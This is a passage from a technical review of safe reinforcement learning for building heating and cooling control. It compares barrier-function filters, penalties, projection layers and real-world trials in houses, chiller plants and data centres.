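The medians also overstate how reliably the barrier performed in spring and autumn. It kept the zone comfortable at most 90.5% of the time in a quarter of the spring episodes, and at most 81.3% of the time in a quarter of the autumn ones. The rule-based controller's results varied little, so its lower spring median may be the better result for an occupant who cares about the bad weeks.

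In summer the barrier policy left the band 41.9% of the time, which shows that the network had not learned a valid certificate for this policy. If all three conditions held everywhere, a zone that started in the band would never leave it, so at least one condition must have failed.

### Does saturated cooling explain the summer result?

The researchers offer two explanations. They argue that sun and outdoor heat pushed the cooling plant to its maximum, so it could not hold 24 °C. The reward also favoured running near the upper limit to save energy, so small errors in the learned barrier let the zone temperature rise above it, to around 25 °C.

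The rule-based controller used the same plant but was outside the band only 10.7% of the time. Limited cooling capacity may explain about that many violations, but the other 31 percentage points come from how the learned controller used the plant. If the cooling ran at full power more often under the learned policy, the policy may have caused this by letting the building warm up earlier. The researchers credit the rules with anticipatory scheduling, but they also describe the setpoints as fixed, which seems inconsistent.

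Operation along the boundary is consistent with the temperatures but not with the energy use. A zone at 25 °C should need less cooling than one held below 24 °C, yet the barrier policy used 16% more energy than the rule-based controller. The researchers suggest it used the extra energy to recover from violations, but they do not publish a breakdown of energy use by fan, compressor or zone that would test this.

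The violations were probably mild. If each were 1 K, they would total about 300 kelvin-hours over 30 summer days. A zone at 25 °C would still have been inside the 20 to 26 °C band that Ziadi and colleagues used. But the fixed setpoints kept the zone within the stricter band far more often and used less energy.

The table does not support the hypothesis, which the researchers accept, that their method matches or beats classical controllers on energy while maintaining the comfort limits. Compared with the rule-based controller, the barrier policy used 34% more energy in spring, 16% more in summer, about the same in winter and 12% less in autumn, and it failed to maintain comfort in summer. The summer result fits their null hypothesis, that the method is uncompetitive on energy or fails to maintain comfort. The data support a narrower claim, that the barrier improved comfort over one penalised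 PPO policy in three seasons. The researchers are more cautious in their abstract, where they write that the method needs substantial improvement before practical use.

### Learning the model and keeping the barrier

The alternative is to keep a barrier such as h = T − 20 and learn the equation that predicts the next temperature. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (2019) describes an early design that combines an ordinary RL algorithm, a barrier controller and a learned model of the system. The barrier restricts exploration to safe policies, which also made learning more efficient in the paper's tests.

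A learned model makes errors, so the filter needs a margin. A Gaussian process is a convenient way to get one, because it predicts a value together with a standard deviation σ, which is small near recorded data and grows away from it. The filter can then require:

predicted next h − 2σ ≥ (1 − gamma) × h

This is the tightened condition from the open-window example, with a margin that varies by situation. With the room at 20.5 °C, 0 °C outdoors and gamma = 0.5, the filter requires 2.1 kW if the model is exact. In familiar weather, with σ = 0.01 K, it requires 2.26 kW, and with σ = 0.05 K it requires 2.9 kW. In weather the building has never recorded, σ might be 0.5 K, and the filter would require 10.1 kW from a 6 kW heater. The filter's optimization problem would then have no solution, so the building needs a fallback for unusual weather.

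Even if the errors are normally distributed, the room's temperature will fall more than 2σ below the prediction in 2.3% of steps, or about twice a day at 15-minute intervals. Most of these errors would use up some of the margin without taking the room below its limit.

CLUE, the controller in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control* (2024), predicts building temperatures with a Gaussian process but does not use a barrier function. It discards plans whose predictions are too uncertain and switches to conventional rules when uncertainty is high. Tuning the model in advance on data from other buildings reduces the data needed from a new one.

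A simulator can also replace the equations. In *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and Liu (2022) find safe actions by querying a black-box simulator, and report no violations during training on simulated robot tasks. For a building, the modelling work then goes into the simulator, which must match the real rooms.

### A barrier on a vehicle heat pump

In the closest published test on thermal hardware, Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) tuned the heat pump that cools the cabin of a battery electric vehicle (*Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*). The algorithm chooses a setpoint for subcooling, which is how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature. More subcooling can raise efficiency, but it also raises the pressure after the compressor, which must stay below 21 bar.

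The study combines a barrier with a Gaussian process that models the reward, a score for efficiency and cooling, as a function of the setpoint. The Gaussian process does not model the heat pump's dynamics. The algorithm uses its uncertainty to choose which setpoint to try next, but not to set a safety margin.

For safety, the algorithm uses a reciprocal barrier function, which grows very large as the pressure nears its limit. When the algorithm goes past the setpoints it has already tried on the risky side, it divides a constant by the barrier value to get the step size, so its steps shrink near the limit. Exploration stops once the estimated pressure is within 1 bar of the limit, a margin the researchers chose in advance. At that point the next step would be 30/170, or about 0.18 °C.

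In simulation, the algorithm started from a known safe setpoint of 15 °C and settled at 23.7 °C after 18 experiments over 1.5 hours, with no violations. The best setpoint, 24 °C, was inside the pressure limit but beyond the 1-bar margin, and settling at 23.7 °C instead lowered the reward by only 0.1%. Random exploration needed 25 experiments, and a method that always tried the most uncertain setpoint needed 22. Both violated the pressure limit, which was almost inevitable because they searched from 3 to 40 °C with no information about safety.

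Garg and colleagues then ran the method on a vehicle in a climate chamber, with pressure limits of 21 and 19 bar. The pressure stayed below the limit both times, and the final efficiency was within 2% of the best. These runs did not test the barrier hard, because the best setpoint was 14.4 °C and the pressure limits corresponded to setpoints of 21.2 and 25.3 °C. One simulated run and two vehicle runs are also too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. The step rule uses pressures averaged after the system has settled, so it does not protect against a brief overshoot while the setpoint is changing.

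### What carries over to buildings

The method suits a building's heat pump or chiller because an engineer can name a safe starting setpoint, the compressor has a pressure limit, and the machine settles within minutes. Garg and colleagues assume that pressure moves in one direction as the setpoint changes, and an engineer would have to check this for the particular machine.

This approach does not suit room temperature. Each vehicle experiment took about five minutes because the heat pump settled quickly, and one experiment had no effect on the next. The one-room model has a time constant of ten hours, so after a 5 °C change it needs about 23 hours to come within 0.5 °C of its final temperature. At that rate, eighteen experiments would take 17 days, during which the weather would change. Heating at noon also affects the room temperature that evening. Enforcing comfort limits therefore requires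 a model of how temperature changes over time, as in the Gaussian-process filter above.

### Why a clean sample leaves gaps

Both approaches rely on a finite set of records. Even if tests at 20.2 °C and 20.4 °C show that a neural network policy heats the room enough, the policy could still switch the heating off at 20.3 °C, which would take the room to 19.79 °C on a freezing day.

The training loss is also weak because it averages over sampled states. Jin and colleagues would like to minimise a loss based on the worst state in each set, but they note that this is hard to compute and that minimising the sampled version may not bring the true loss to zero. Their formula averages before clipping at zero, so strongly negative values at some states can cancel a violation at another.

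The records also cover only conditions the policy has encountered, so a policy trained mostly in mild weather provides little data about heat waves. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) describes a more careful procedure, which collects data inside the region certified so far, refines a learned model and then enlarges the region. The procedure aims to avoid violations in practice, and the paper states that end-to-end formal guarantees are not a goal.

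Lipschitz constants can extend a guarantee from sampled states to the states between them, as in the certificate of Ziadi and colleagues. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) applies them to the barrier itself. The barrier's value at a grid point approximates its value at nearby states, with an error of at most the distance between them times the barrier's Lipschitz constant.

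Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, calculate how close the samples must be. To prove that the safe set is invariant, every state must lie within this distance of a sample:

distance = (δ + (1 − gamma) × m) / L

Here δ is the amount by which every sample exceeds the barrier condition, m is the smallest margin in the layer of states under test, and L is the largest ratio of the difference in margin after one step to the difference in state before it. With δ = 0.01 K, gamma = 0.5 and L = 1, the distance is 0.01 K at the comfort limit but 0.51 K where the margin is at least 1 K. Samples can therefore be sparse in the middle of the comfort band but must be dense at its edge.

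Dense sampling becomes impractical as the number of zones grows. Covering a 4 °C band to within 0.01 K takes 200 points for one zone and more than 10^18 for eight. The bound L is also hard to obtain for a real building. For a neural policy, a program can calculate a bound from the network's weights. Ziadi and colleagues obtained 8.3 this way, compared with 19.8 from a cruder layer-by-layer product, but their constants for the building were only estimates from data. The 12-level heat-pump policy has no such bound because its output jumps from one level to the next.

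### What verification would add

Verification is a calculation that attempts to prove the barrier conditions for every state in a region. A failed attempt often produces a state that violates them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for NN-controlled Systems with Neural Barrier Certificate Guidance*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) train a neural controller by alternating between improving it and verifying its barrier, and the final controller has a proven barrier. Simpler policies, such as the decision trees of An and colleagues, are easier to verify.

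*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) avoids dense sampling by using monotonicity, a property that many thermal models share. In a monotone system, a higher state or input never leads to a lower next state. The one-room model is monotone because a warmer room, warmer weather or more heating never lowers the next temperature. With 4 kW of heating, one simulation can therefore check the lower limit for all room temperatures between 20 and 20.5 °C and all outdoor temperatures between 0 and 5 °C. The simulation starts from the coldest case, 20 °C indoors and 0 °C outdoors. The room stays at exactly 20 °C, so in every other case the next temperature is at least 20 °C.

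Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000, but did not test buildings. Under mild assumptions, the number of simulator runs their method needs grows in proportion to the number of variables instead of exponentially.

A controller can reverse the temperature order of two rooms. An on-off thermostat that supplies 6 kW below 20 °C and nothing above it takes one room from 19.9 to 20.15 °C and another from 20.1 to 19.6 °C, so the room that started warmer ends up colder. To prevent this, either the heating level must remain an input that the method chooses, or the engineer must design the policy to preserve the order.

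A verifier could not have proved the barrier valid for the BOREALIS summer policy, but a failing state would have provided a starting point for retraining. A successful proof would still have covered only the BOPTEST emulator. Using the policy in the real office would require a margin for the difference between the emulator and the building, estimated from measurements in the office.

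## Experiments with other ways of enforcing the same limits

Some alternatives to barrier functions also correct the policy's commands but use a different test to do so. Others leave the commands alone and change what the controller optimises, through a constraint or a heavier penalty. Experiments with these methods also show how much energy it takes to remove violations, which the STEMS results were rounded too coarsely to show.

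### A comfort filter that corrects its own model

A policy trained in one building may have to run in another, where the filter's model is wrong. *Online Comfort-Constrained HVAC Control via Feature Transfer* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for this case. The filter's model predicts the next zone temperature as a weighted sum of features, which are neural networks trained on data from the original building. In the new building, the filter keeps the features and re-estimates the weights from measurements.

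The filter starts with two weeks of records from the new building's ordinary controller. A set of weights is plausible if it reproduces every record to within a fixed error W, and each new measurement can rule out more sets. At every step, the filter picks one plausible set and looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal that keeps the predicted temperature at least W + ε inside the comfort band, where ε is a small extra margin. This is the tightened barrier condition with gamma = 1. A slack variable lets the filter accept a smaller margin in exchange for a penalty.

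Yu and colleagues guarantee that the filter causes only a finite number of comfort violations, even with the worst possible errors. The one-room model shows why. Suppose an open window cools the room by an unknown constant amount, between 0 and 0.125 K per step, and that W and ε are both 0.01 K. The filter assumes a value for this extra cooling and keeps the predicted temperature at 20.02 °C or above. If the room still ends the step below 20 °C, it cooled over 0.02 K more than predicted. Other errors account for at most 0.01 K of that, so the true extra cooling is more than 0.01 K above the assumed value. Each violation therefore removes at least 0.01 K from the 0.125 K range of possible values, so there can be at most 12.

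The margin ε makes the number of violations finite. Without it, a violation might rule out only a tiny part of the range, so any number could follow. An ε of 0.05 K cuts the maximum to two violations but keeps the room slightly warmer.

With many weights, the filter's chosen values could move back and forth, changing a little at each violation. Yu and colleagues choose the weights by nested convex body chasing, which picks points from a shrinking set while limiting the total distance between successive picks. Each violation forces a move of at least a minimum length, so the number of violations is at most the total distance divided by that length.

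This guarantee is weaker than forward invariance because it does not limit the size or timing of violations. It also requires W to cover every error, including errors in features learned in a different building. The argument works only if the filter has not relaxed the limit through slack. On a day too cold for the heater to maintain the limit, violations give no information about the weights and can continue indefinitely.

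Yu and colleagues tested the filter in EnergyPlus with 870 policies trained in a five-zone building in January weather. They simulated a new building, a 15-zone office, in January and July in 19 US climates, and the controllers set only the dampers. Compared with the most energy-efficient alternative, the filter cut violations by 81% and used 11% more energy. Compared with the alternative that had the fewest violations, it cut them by 59% and used 8% more energy.

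Based on these figures, switching from the most efficient alternative to the one with the fewest violations removed about 54% of the violations for about 3% more energy. Switching from there to the filter removed a further 27% of the original number for about 8% more energy, so each additional violation avoided took roughly five times as much extra energy.

### Limits on the temperature a house would settle at

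*Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) bases its filter on the indoor temperature a house would eventually reach if cooling power and weather stayed constant, instead of predicting the next step. The filter allows only cooling powers that would keep this temperature between 18 and 22 °C, and moves any other value the policy proposes to the nearest allowed one. A penalty proportional to the correction trains the policy to propose allowed values itself. A formula gives the limits, so the filter needs little computing power.

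In the one-room model at 0 °C outdoors, the same rule would allow between 4 and 4.8 kW of heating, which corresponds to settled temperatures of 20 to 24 °C. The rule keeps this room in its band because the temperature always moves straight towards the settled value. But it is stricter than necessary, because it requires at least 4 kW even when the room is at 24 °C and could stay in its band without heat for an hour and three-quarters.

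The rule fails when a building stores heat in more than one place. In the floor-heating model at 0 °C outdoors, with the room starting at 20.2 °C and the slab at 22 °C, the room falls to 19.1 °C over nearly three hours before it starts to warm, even at 4.8 kW, the highest power allowed. The room would settle at a safe 24 °C, but it passes through unsafe temperatures first. Limiting the settled state therefore doesn't guarantee forward invariance, which requires every state along the path to be safe.

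Huo and colleagues simulated a house with four heat stores: the indoor air, the walls, the attic and the internal mass. If their published constants are in the usual units, the internal mass alone takes about 17 days to get most of the way to a new steady temperature, while the weather changes by the hour. The indoor temperature still stayed between 18 and 22 °C over the simulated day. They attribute this precision to the filter having the exact parameters of the simulated house.

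*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) describes a controller that sets the water temperature of a radiant heating system every 15 minutes. It treats comfort as a hard constraint over a plan of 12 steps (three hours), not just the next step, so heating can start well before the room nears its limit, as it does with a predictive safety filter.

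### A budget for heating energy

The filter of Jüni and colleagues enforces a limit on energy use that the grid operator requests for a few hours. At each step it divides the energy left in the budget by the time left, which gives the average power the room can still use. The policy may exceed this average by a tolerance, which is larger when the room is cold or electricity is cheap and shrinks towards the end of the period.

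Although Jüni and colleagues do not describe it this way, the rule has the form of a barrier condition. Let E be the energy left, n the number of steps left and τ the tolerance. A step may use at most (1 + τ) × E/n, so:

next E ≥ (1 − (1 + τ)/n) × E

This is the discrete-time condition with the remaining budget as the margin and (1 + τ)/n as the decay rate. With a budget of 8 kWh for four hours and a tolerance of 0.2, the first 15-minute step may use 7.5% of the budget, or 0.6 kWh. The budget cannot go negative as long as the tolerance reaches zero by the last step.

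An energy budget is much easier to guarantee than a temperature. The controller can measure the energy it has used and can always turn the heating off, so the filter needs neither a building model nor a weather forecast. It does need heat delivery to be proportional to the valve opening. The published formula sets the budget at the building's usual consumption and leaves out the requested reduction, which is probably a notation error.

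Jüni and colleagues simulated one bedroom of a Swiss apartment for a month, using a thermal model trained on its recorded data. They set the comfort band unusually high, at 23.5 to 25 °C, because the sunny room otherwise needs little heating.

| Controller | Discomfort (Kelvin-hours) | Energy (kWh) | Cost (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 97.1 | 134.6 | 40.75 |
| Learned, no grid requests | 75.6 | 68.0 | 21.41 |
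| Learned, grid requests, no filter | 100.6 | 63.7 | 18.07 |
| Learned, grid requests and filter | 103.6 | 69.0 | 19.42 |

The grid requests caused most of the extra discomfort, adding 25 Kelvin-hours. The filter added 3 more and raised the cost by 7%, but with it the apartment met every request, which the unfiltered policy did not. The filtered controller had 45.5% less discomfort than the rule-based one over three days, but 7% more over the month.

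### Fallback and projection in multi-energy systems

Multi-energy systems supply and store several forms of energy, such as electricity and heat. In *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (2023), Ceusters, Camargo and colleagues proposed two filters for these systems, SafeFallback and GiveSafe. Both test an action against constraint functions that the engineer writes separately from the learning algorithm. Neither solves an optimisation problem, so the functions need not be linear. SafeFallback replaces a rejected action with one from a policy already known to be safe.

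The limits hold during training as well as afterwards, and Ceusters and colleagues demonstrated this with policies that act at random. Their comparison scores each controller's utility as a percentage of what unfiltered RL achieves:

| Controller | Utility at the start of training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered RL | 35.5% |
| OptLayer, an earlier projection method | 77.8% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% |

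SafeFallback ended slightly ahead of unfiltered RL, at 102.9%. Its early lead matters more than the final difference, especially if the policy trains on a real site. That early lead probably comes from the fallback policy, which is a reasonable controller on its own. The guarantee depends on the constraint functions being correct.

A later layer by the same group, OptLayerPolicy, combines projection with a fallback. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) applies it to a home with a battery and an electric car. The layer corrects the proposed charging powers so that the house stays within its grid limit. If the correction would be too large, the battery switches to its standard mode, which is designed to use the home's own solar power. The layer then recalculates how fast the car may charge, because full-speed charging could still trip the main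 circuit breaker.

The published objective squares the sum of the two corrections instead of adding their squares, so opposite changes cancel. If the proposals exceed the limit by 2 kW, cutting the car's charging by 2 kW scores the same as cutting it by 5 kW and raising the battery's by 3 kW. Adding the squares would cut each by 1 kW, the closest action in the usual sense. The grid limit holds in every case, but the formula as printed does not keep the result close to the policy's split between the two devices.

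### Soft and hard comfort limits in one house

Liebeskind and colleagues compared soft and hard versions of the same comfort limit in the BOPTEST heat-pump house. The soft version adds a weighted discomfort penalty to energy use, while the hard version requires zero violations. They tested both versions with MPC and with two RL algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG).

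No controller could avoid every violation in this house, so both methods instead put a very large weight on violations. The hard MPC used a fixed weight of 1,000, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 changed energy use by only 0.7%. The hard RL policies used a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm raises during training while violations exceed an allowed amount. The allowed amount was zero, so the multiplier could only rise, and it reached its cap of 100 in all ten runs. The energy use of these policies therefore depends on where the researchers set the cap.

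The table compares the hard version with the soft version at a weight of 2, the largest in the main comparison. The last column converts the results to the whole 192 m² house.

| Method | Extra energy | Reduction in discomfort | Electricity per Kelvin-hour avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 7% | 33% | 13 kWh |
| SAC | 33% | 43% | 25 kWh |
| DDPG | 30% | 11% | 75 kWh |

Avoiding one Kelvin-hour took far less energy at low weights. It took 0.08 to 0.6 kWh at weights from 0.05 to 0.4. The figure reached 6.5 kWh at weights between 0.4 and 2, and in the hard version it was at least about a hundred times the low-weight figure.

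Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the formulation and the weight affect energy use more than the algorithm does, because the formulation changed energy use by 7 to 33% while the algorithms differed by at most 2%. The 2% figure holds only at a weight of 2. Among the hard versions, the RL policies used 20 to 22% more energy than MPC and had more discomfort. So the algorithm matters a good deal when the limit is strict, although MPC also had better information.

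The better controller also depended on the weather. Soft MPC gave the better trade-off between energy and comfort at most settings in the two cold test periods, while SAC did in the mildest period.

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Heat Pump Control*, Zhang, Frison and colleagues (2024) set the penalty another way, by adding a logarithmic barrier to the training loss. This term rises ever more steeply as the expected violations approach their limit. Past a certain point it rises linearly, so training still works after the policy breaks the limit. Unlike a control barrier function used as a safety filter, this barrier only shapes the policy during training and does not correct its actions at run time.

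The tests used two simulated houses with a 20 °C target and 10,000 days of training. The logarithmic barrier kept the policy exploring close to the limit, where the cheapest safe behaviour lies. A Lagrange multiplier made training unstable, and fixed penalties kept the rooms comfortable but used more energy. The MPC used for comparison had a single fixed weight on comfort, which makes it a weak benchmark because the results of Liebeskind and colleagues depend strongly on that weight.

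### Penalties and projection across many buildings

The Smart Buildings Challenge, a 2026 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, requires one controller that can run commercial buildings it has never seen. The score weights comfort at 0.6, and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.2 each. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) used the challenge to compare penalties and constraints while holding everything else fixed.

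The analysis depends on the shadow price, which is the extra cost of tightening a limit slightly. In the one-room model, it is the cost of the 0.2 kWh of heat that keeps the room one degree warmer for an hour. A penalty prevents violations only if it is higher than the shadow price.

Chen and colleagues compared soft and hard limits in an MPC that plans one five-minute step ahead, using 30 scenarios of 30 days each. With a penalty weight of 10,000 or more, the soft MPC matched the hard one to within 0.2%. At 3,000, its comfort loss was six times as high and its overall score was 7.5% worse. At 1,000, it largely stopped heating and cooling for comfort.

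A hard comfort limit makes sense only if the weight on comfort exceeds its shadow price. The competition's comfort weight was about four times the shadow price, so the hard limit was the right choice. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with a comfort weight below about 0.15, the soft MPC did better, by up to 28%.

A penalty weight of 10,000 was best on the original scenarios, but on 48 new buildings it scored 3.9% worse than the hard limit, and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. To be safe everywhere, a weight must exceed the highest shadow price of any building, and then it gives the same result as the hard limit.

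Chen and colleagues also trained PPO policies with a fixed penalty, an adaptive penalty and a projection layer. The projection layer uses a model that the controller updates as it runs, and moves each zone's airflow and heating to the nearest values that the model predicts will keep the next temperature in the band. If no such values exist, it leaves the policy's action unchanged. The table gives the weighted comfort loss and the combined energy and carbon loss, both in thousandths per step, on four scenarios not used in training.

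| Training steps | Fixed penalty: comfort | Fixed penalty: energy and carbon | Adaptive penalty: comfort | Adaptive penalty: energy and carbon | Projection: comfort | Projection: energy and carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21.9 | 70.4 | 21.3 | 71.9 | 0.14 | 61.3 |
| 1.2 million | 10.1 | 38.6 | 0.6 | 37.2 | 0.12 | 39.9 |
| 3 million | 21.2 | 25.9 | 1.6 | 26.4 | 0.13 | 57.1 |

The projection kept comfort loss very low from the start, about 150 times lower than with either penalty at 50,000 steps. At 1.2 million steps, its energy and carbon loss was only 3% above the fixed penalty's and 7% above the adaptive penalty's.

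By 3 million steps, however, the projected policy used more than twice as much energy and carbon as the others. Chen and colleagues could not identify the cause. One possible cause they name is that the algorithm learns from the policy's own action while the building receives the corrected one. This mismatch is called action aliasing, and their policy had no correction penalty to counter it. The late results come from two training runs, so they suggest a risk but don't reliably measure its size.

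On the competition's hidden buildings, the hard MPC scored 0.0119 (lower is better). The best learned policy, which used the adaptive penalty, scored 0.0354, and the projected policy scored 0.0499.

### Where the comparisons agree

Both studies support the theory that a large enough penalty acts like a hard limit in MPC, so the choice between the two there is mostly a matter of convenience. Adaptive penalties did not settle in either study. The multiplier hit its cap of 100 in every run of Liebeskind and colleagues, and reached 50 and 61 in the two longest runs of Chen and colleagues, where it was still rising. In both cases the policy could not reach the target, so the multiplier's final value depended as much on the cap or the length of training as on the building.

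Fixed penalties in RL worked well in the study of the single house, but in the competition buildings the policy never learned to respect the limit. Chen and colleagues suspect that a single reward shared by all zones hides each zone's violations. Tuning may also explain some of the difference, because Liebeskind and colleagues tuned their settings for every weight, while Chen and colleagues used standard ones.

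The one-room model shows why preventing the last violations takes so much energy. If a room is cold for hours, warming it by a degree takes 0.2 kWh of heat for each Kelvin-hour of discomfort avoided. Once violations are rare and hard to predict, the controller has to keep the room warmer all day to prevent them. A permanent margin of 0.25 K takes 1.2 kWh a day, and if it prevents only 0.1 Kelvin-hours of discomfort a day, that is 12 kWh per Kelvin-hour. A more accurate model or forecast needs a smaller margin, which probably explains why the last improvements took the least energy with MPC.

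### What a barrier condition adds

A one-step projection onto the comfort band is the same as a barrier filter with gamma = 1 on the temperature limit. It works reasonably well when heating reaches the room within one step, as in the competition buildings, where heat arrives with the supply air. It is less suited to floor heating, which takes longer to warm the room, because it looks only one step ahead.

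Suppose the floor-heated room is at a steady 22 °C, with the slab at 26.4 °C and 0 °C outdoors, and the policy stops heating. The one-step projection allows this for 4.75 hours because the next temperature is always above 20 °C. It then predicts a violation that no heating command can prevent, because the heat would arrive too late. Even at full power from that moment, the room spends about three hours below 20 °C.

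| Filter | Heat used in the first 4.75 hours | Lowest room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| One-step projection, then full power | 0 kWh | 19.8 °C |
| Barrier based on a full-power backup run, gamma = 1 | 2.6 kWh | 20.0 °C |
| Higher-order barrier, gamma = 0.1 | 8.9 kWh | above 20 °C |

Holding the room at 22 °C would take 20.9 kWh over the same period. The barrier based on a backup run prevents the violation because its safe set includes the slab temperature, and it still lets the controller delay heating for most of the time it otherwise could. The higher-order barrier also prevents the violation but allows a smaller delay, since it makes the room temperature approach its limit slowly. Most of the benefit comes from a well-chosen safe set. A low gamma is a simpler substitute but uses more energy.

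Unlike a large penalty, a barrier filter enforces limits that do not depend on a weight or on how well training went. A penalty needs no model at run time and can teach a policy to heat early, but the policy may meet its limits only in situations like those it trained on. In the BOPTEST house, a penalty weight of 100 improved comfort but used much more energy. A filter on top of a policy trained with a moderate weight might reach the same comfort with less energy, since it would correct only the steps that need it. Liebeskind and colleagues did not test this combination.

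None of these experiments isolates the effect of the barrier condition. Yu and colleagues varied the model behind the filter, Chen and colleagues compared projection with penalties, and the STEMS comparison removed the filter. A direct test would keep the policy, thermal model and comfort band the same and change only gamma or the safe set. It would also compare filters and penalties at equal energy use. The BOPTEST heat-pump house would suit this test because its floor heating responds slowly enough for a one-step projection to fail.

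## What trials in real buildings show

Engineers who run learned controllers in real buildings have mostly relied on fixed limits on commands, a conventional controller that can take over, and a person who can switch the learned controller off. Trials in two occupied houses, two commercial cooling plants and Google's data centres did not use control barrier functions, so they show how other safety layers work in practice but do not test the barrier condition.

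Trials of learned controllers in real buildings are scarce. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) counted only 43 days of earlier published reinforcement learning (RL) tests in homes, across four studies. Su and colleagues found that RL research on power systems rarely uses real equipment, and that the exceptions are mainly in low-risk settings such as building energy management.

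### A month in an occupied house

Mulayim and colleagues ran an RL controller and an MPC controller for about a month each in a 208 m² 1920s house in West Lafayette, Indiana, with a heat pump and electric backup heating. Once an hour, the controller under test sent the thermostat a new setpoint, and the heat pump's own controls ran the equipment to meet it. The RL controller planned with a small thermal model. It first learned from past records to imitate the house's existing control, then adjusted its model and its priorities every night.

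The table compares both controllers with the house's ordinary thermostat control. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Ordinary control | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Energy saved, adjusted for the indoor–outdoor difference | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
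| Average predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

Much of the RL controller's saving came from keeping the house cooler, at 1.2 °C below the occupants' average preferred temperature of 19.5 °C. The second row removes this effect, and MPC does better there. Neither difference between the two controllers is statistically significant.

The occupants could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times under RL. The first report came on the second day, when the house became cold, even though the imitation phase was meant to provide a safe start. The other two came when the setpoint and the room were both at 18 °C, the occupants' stated preference for that time of day, so a violation count based on their schedule would have missed both.

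The safety layer was a fixed rule that barred both controllers from choosing setpoints below 17 °C. The rule needs no thermal model, because the thermostat measures the temperature and turns on the heating, but the heater must be powerful enough to hold 17 °C. In the one-room model, a 6 kW heater can do this only down to −13 °C outdoors.

The ban protects against a dangerously cold house but does little for comfort. The occupants wanted 20 °C in the daytime, so the policy could have kept the house 3 °C too cold all day without reaching the limit. Mulayim and colleagues do not report how often the ban blocked a setpoint, so it is unclear whether it ever changed how the house was heated.

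### Google's cooling trials

Google's work began in its own data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes neural networks that predicted every five minutes how possible actions would affect energy use. The software discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against limits the operators had set. The data centre's local control system then checked the chosen action again. If the learned controller broke a limit, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. Operators could return to conventional rules at any time.

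In the company's own announcement, Gamble and Gao report average savings of around 30% and say the team deliberately confined the controller to a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings. Jadhav and Liu (2026) note in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* that an earlier Google claim of a 40% reduction drew criticism for its lack of peer review.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials of a similar method, run with the building-controls company Trane, on two commercial chiller plants, which cool the water used for air conditioning. One plant served several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, with the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller running on alternate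 days. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its own commands and 24 limits on sensor readings, such as the temperature of the chilled water. It could guarantee the command limits by never considering an action that broke them. The sensor limits depended on a prediction. Ten neural networks estimated the highest or lowest reading over the next 15 minutes for each of up to 100,000 candidate actions. The controller kept an action only if

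average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

and reversed the signs for lower limits. It then usually chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of steps it tried a promising but less certain action instead, which is about 14 times a day at five-minute intervals.

The building's control system ran its own safety checks and could alter the learned controller's commands. The learned controller could act only after an operator turned on a switch, and either Trane or Google's team could turn it off. Control also returned automatically to the conventional rules if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action.

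Luo and colleagues recorded how often each sensor limit held, averaged over one of the trials. The learned controller met the limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. The researchers based their claim that occupants stayed comfortable on these limits, not on a count of hours when rooms were too warm. During the work, they and Trane relaxed some limits that were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too.

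*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the Trane work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Two thousand hours in a data centre

Offline RL trains a policy on records of past operation, so the policy does not have to experiment on working equipment. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to a data centre in commercial use. In 2,000 hours of short and long experiments, they saved 14 to 21% of the cooling energy and reported no violation of safety or operating limits.

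Two thousand hours is about 83 days. If each day were an independent test, a record with no violations would still be consistent with up to a 3.5% chance of a violation per day at 95% confidence, or about 13 days a year. Successive days are not independent, so the actual evidence is weaker. It is still a much longer violation-free record than a month in one house could provide.

### A budget for cold rooms

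Another approach allows some violations but limits their total. In *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, Shi and Jones (2026) tested this in an occupied Swiss house with a heat pump and underfloor heating. Their controller uses model predictive control rather than a learned policy, but it learns its thermal model from five days of measurements and refits it every hour.

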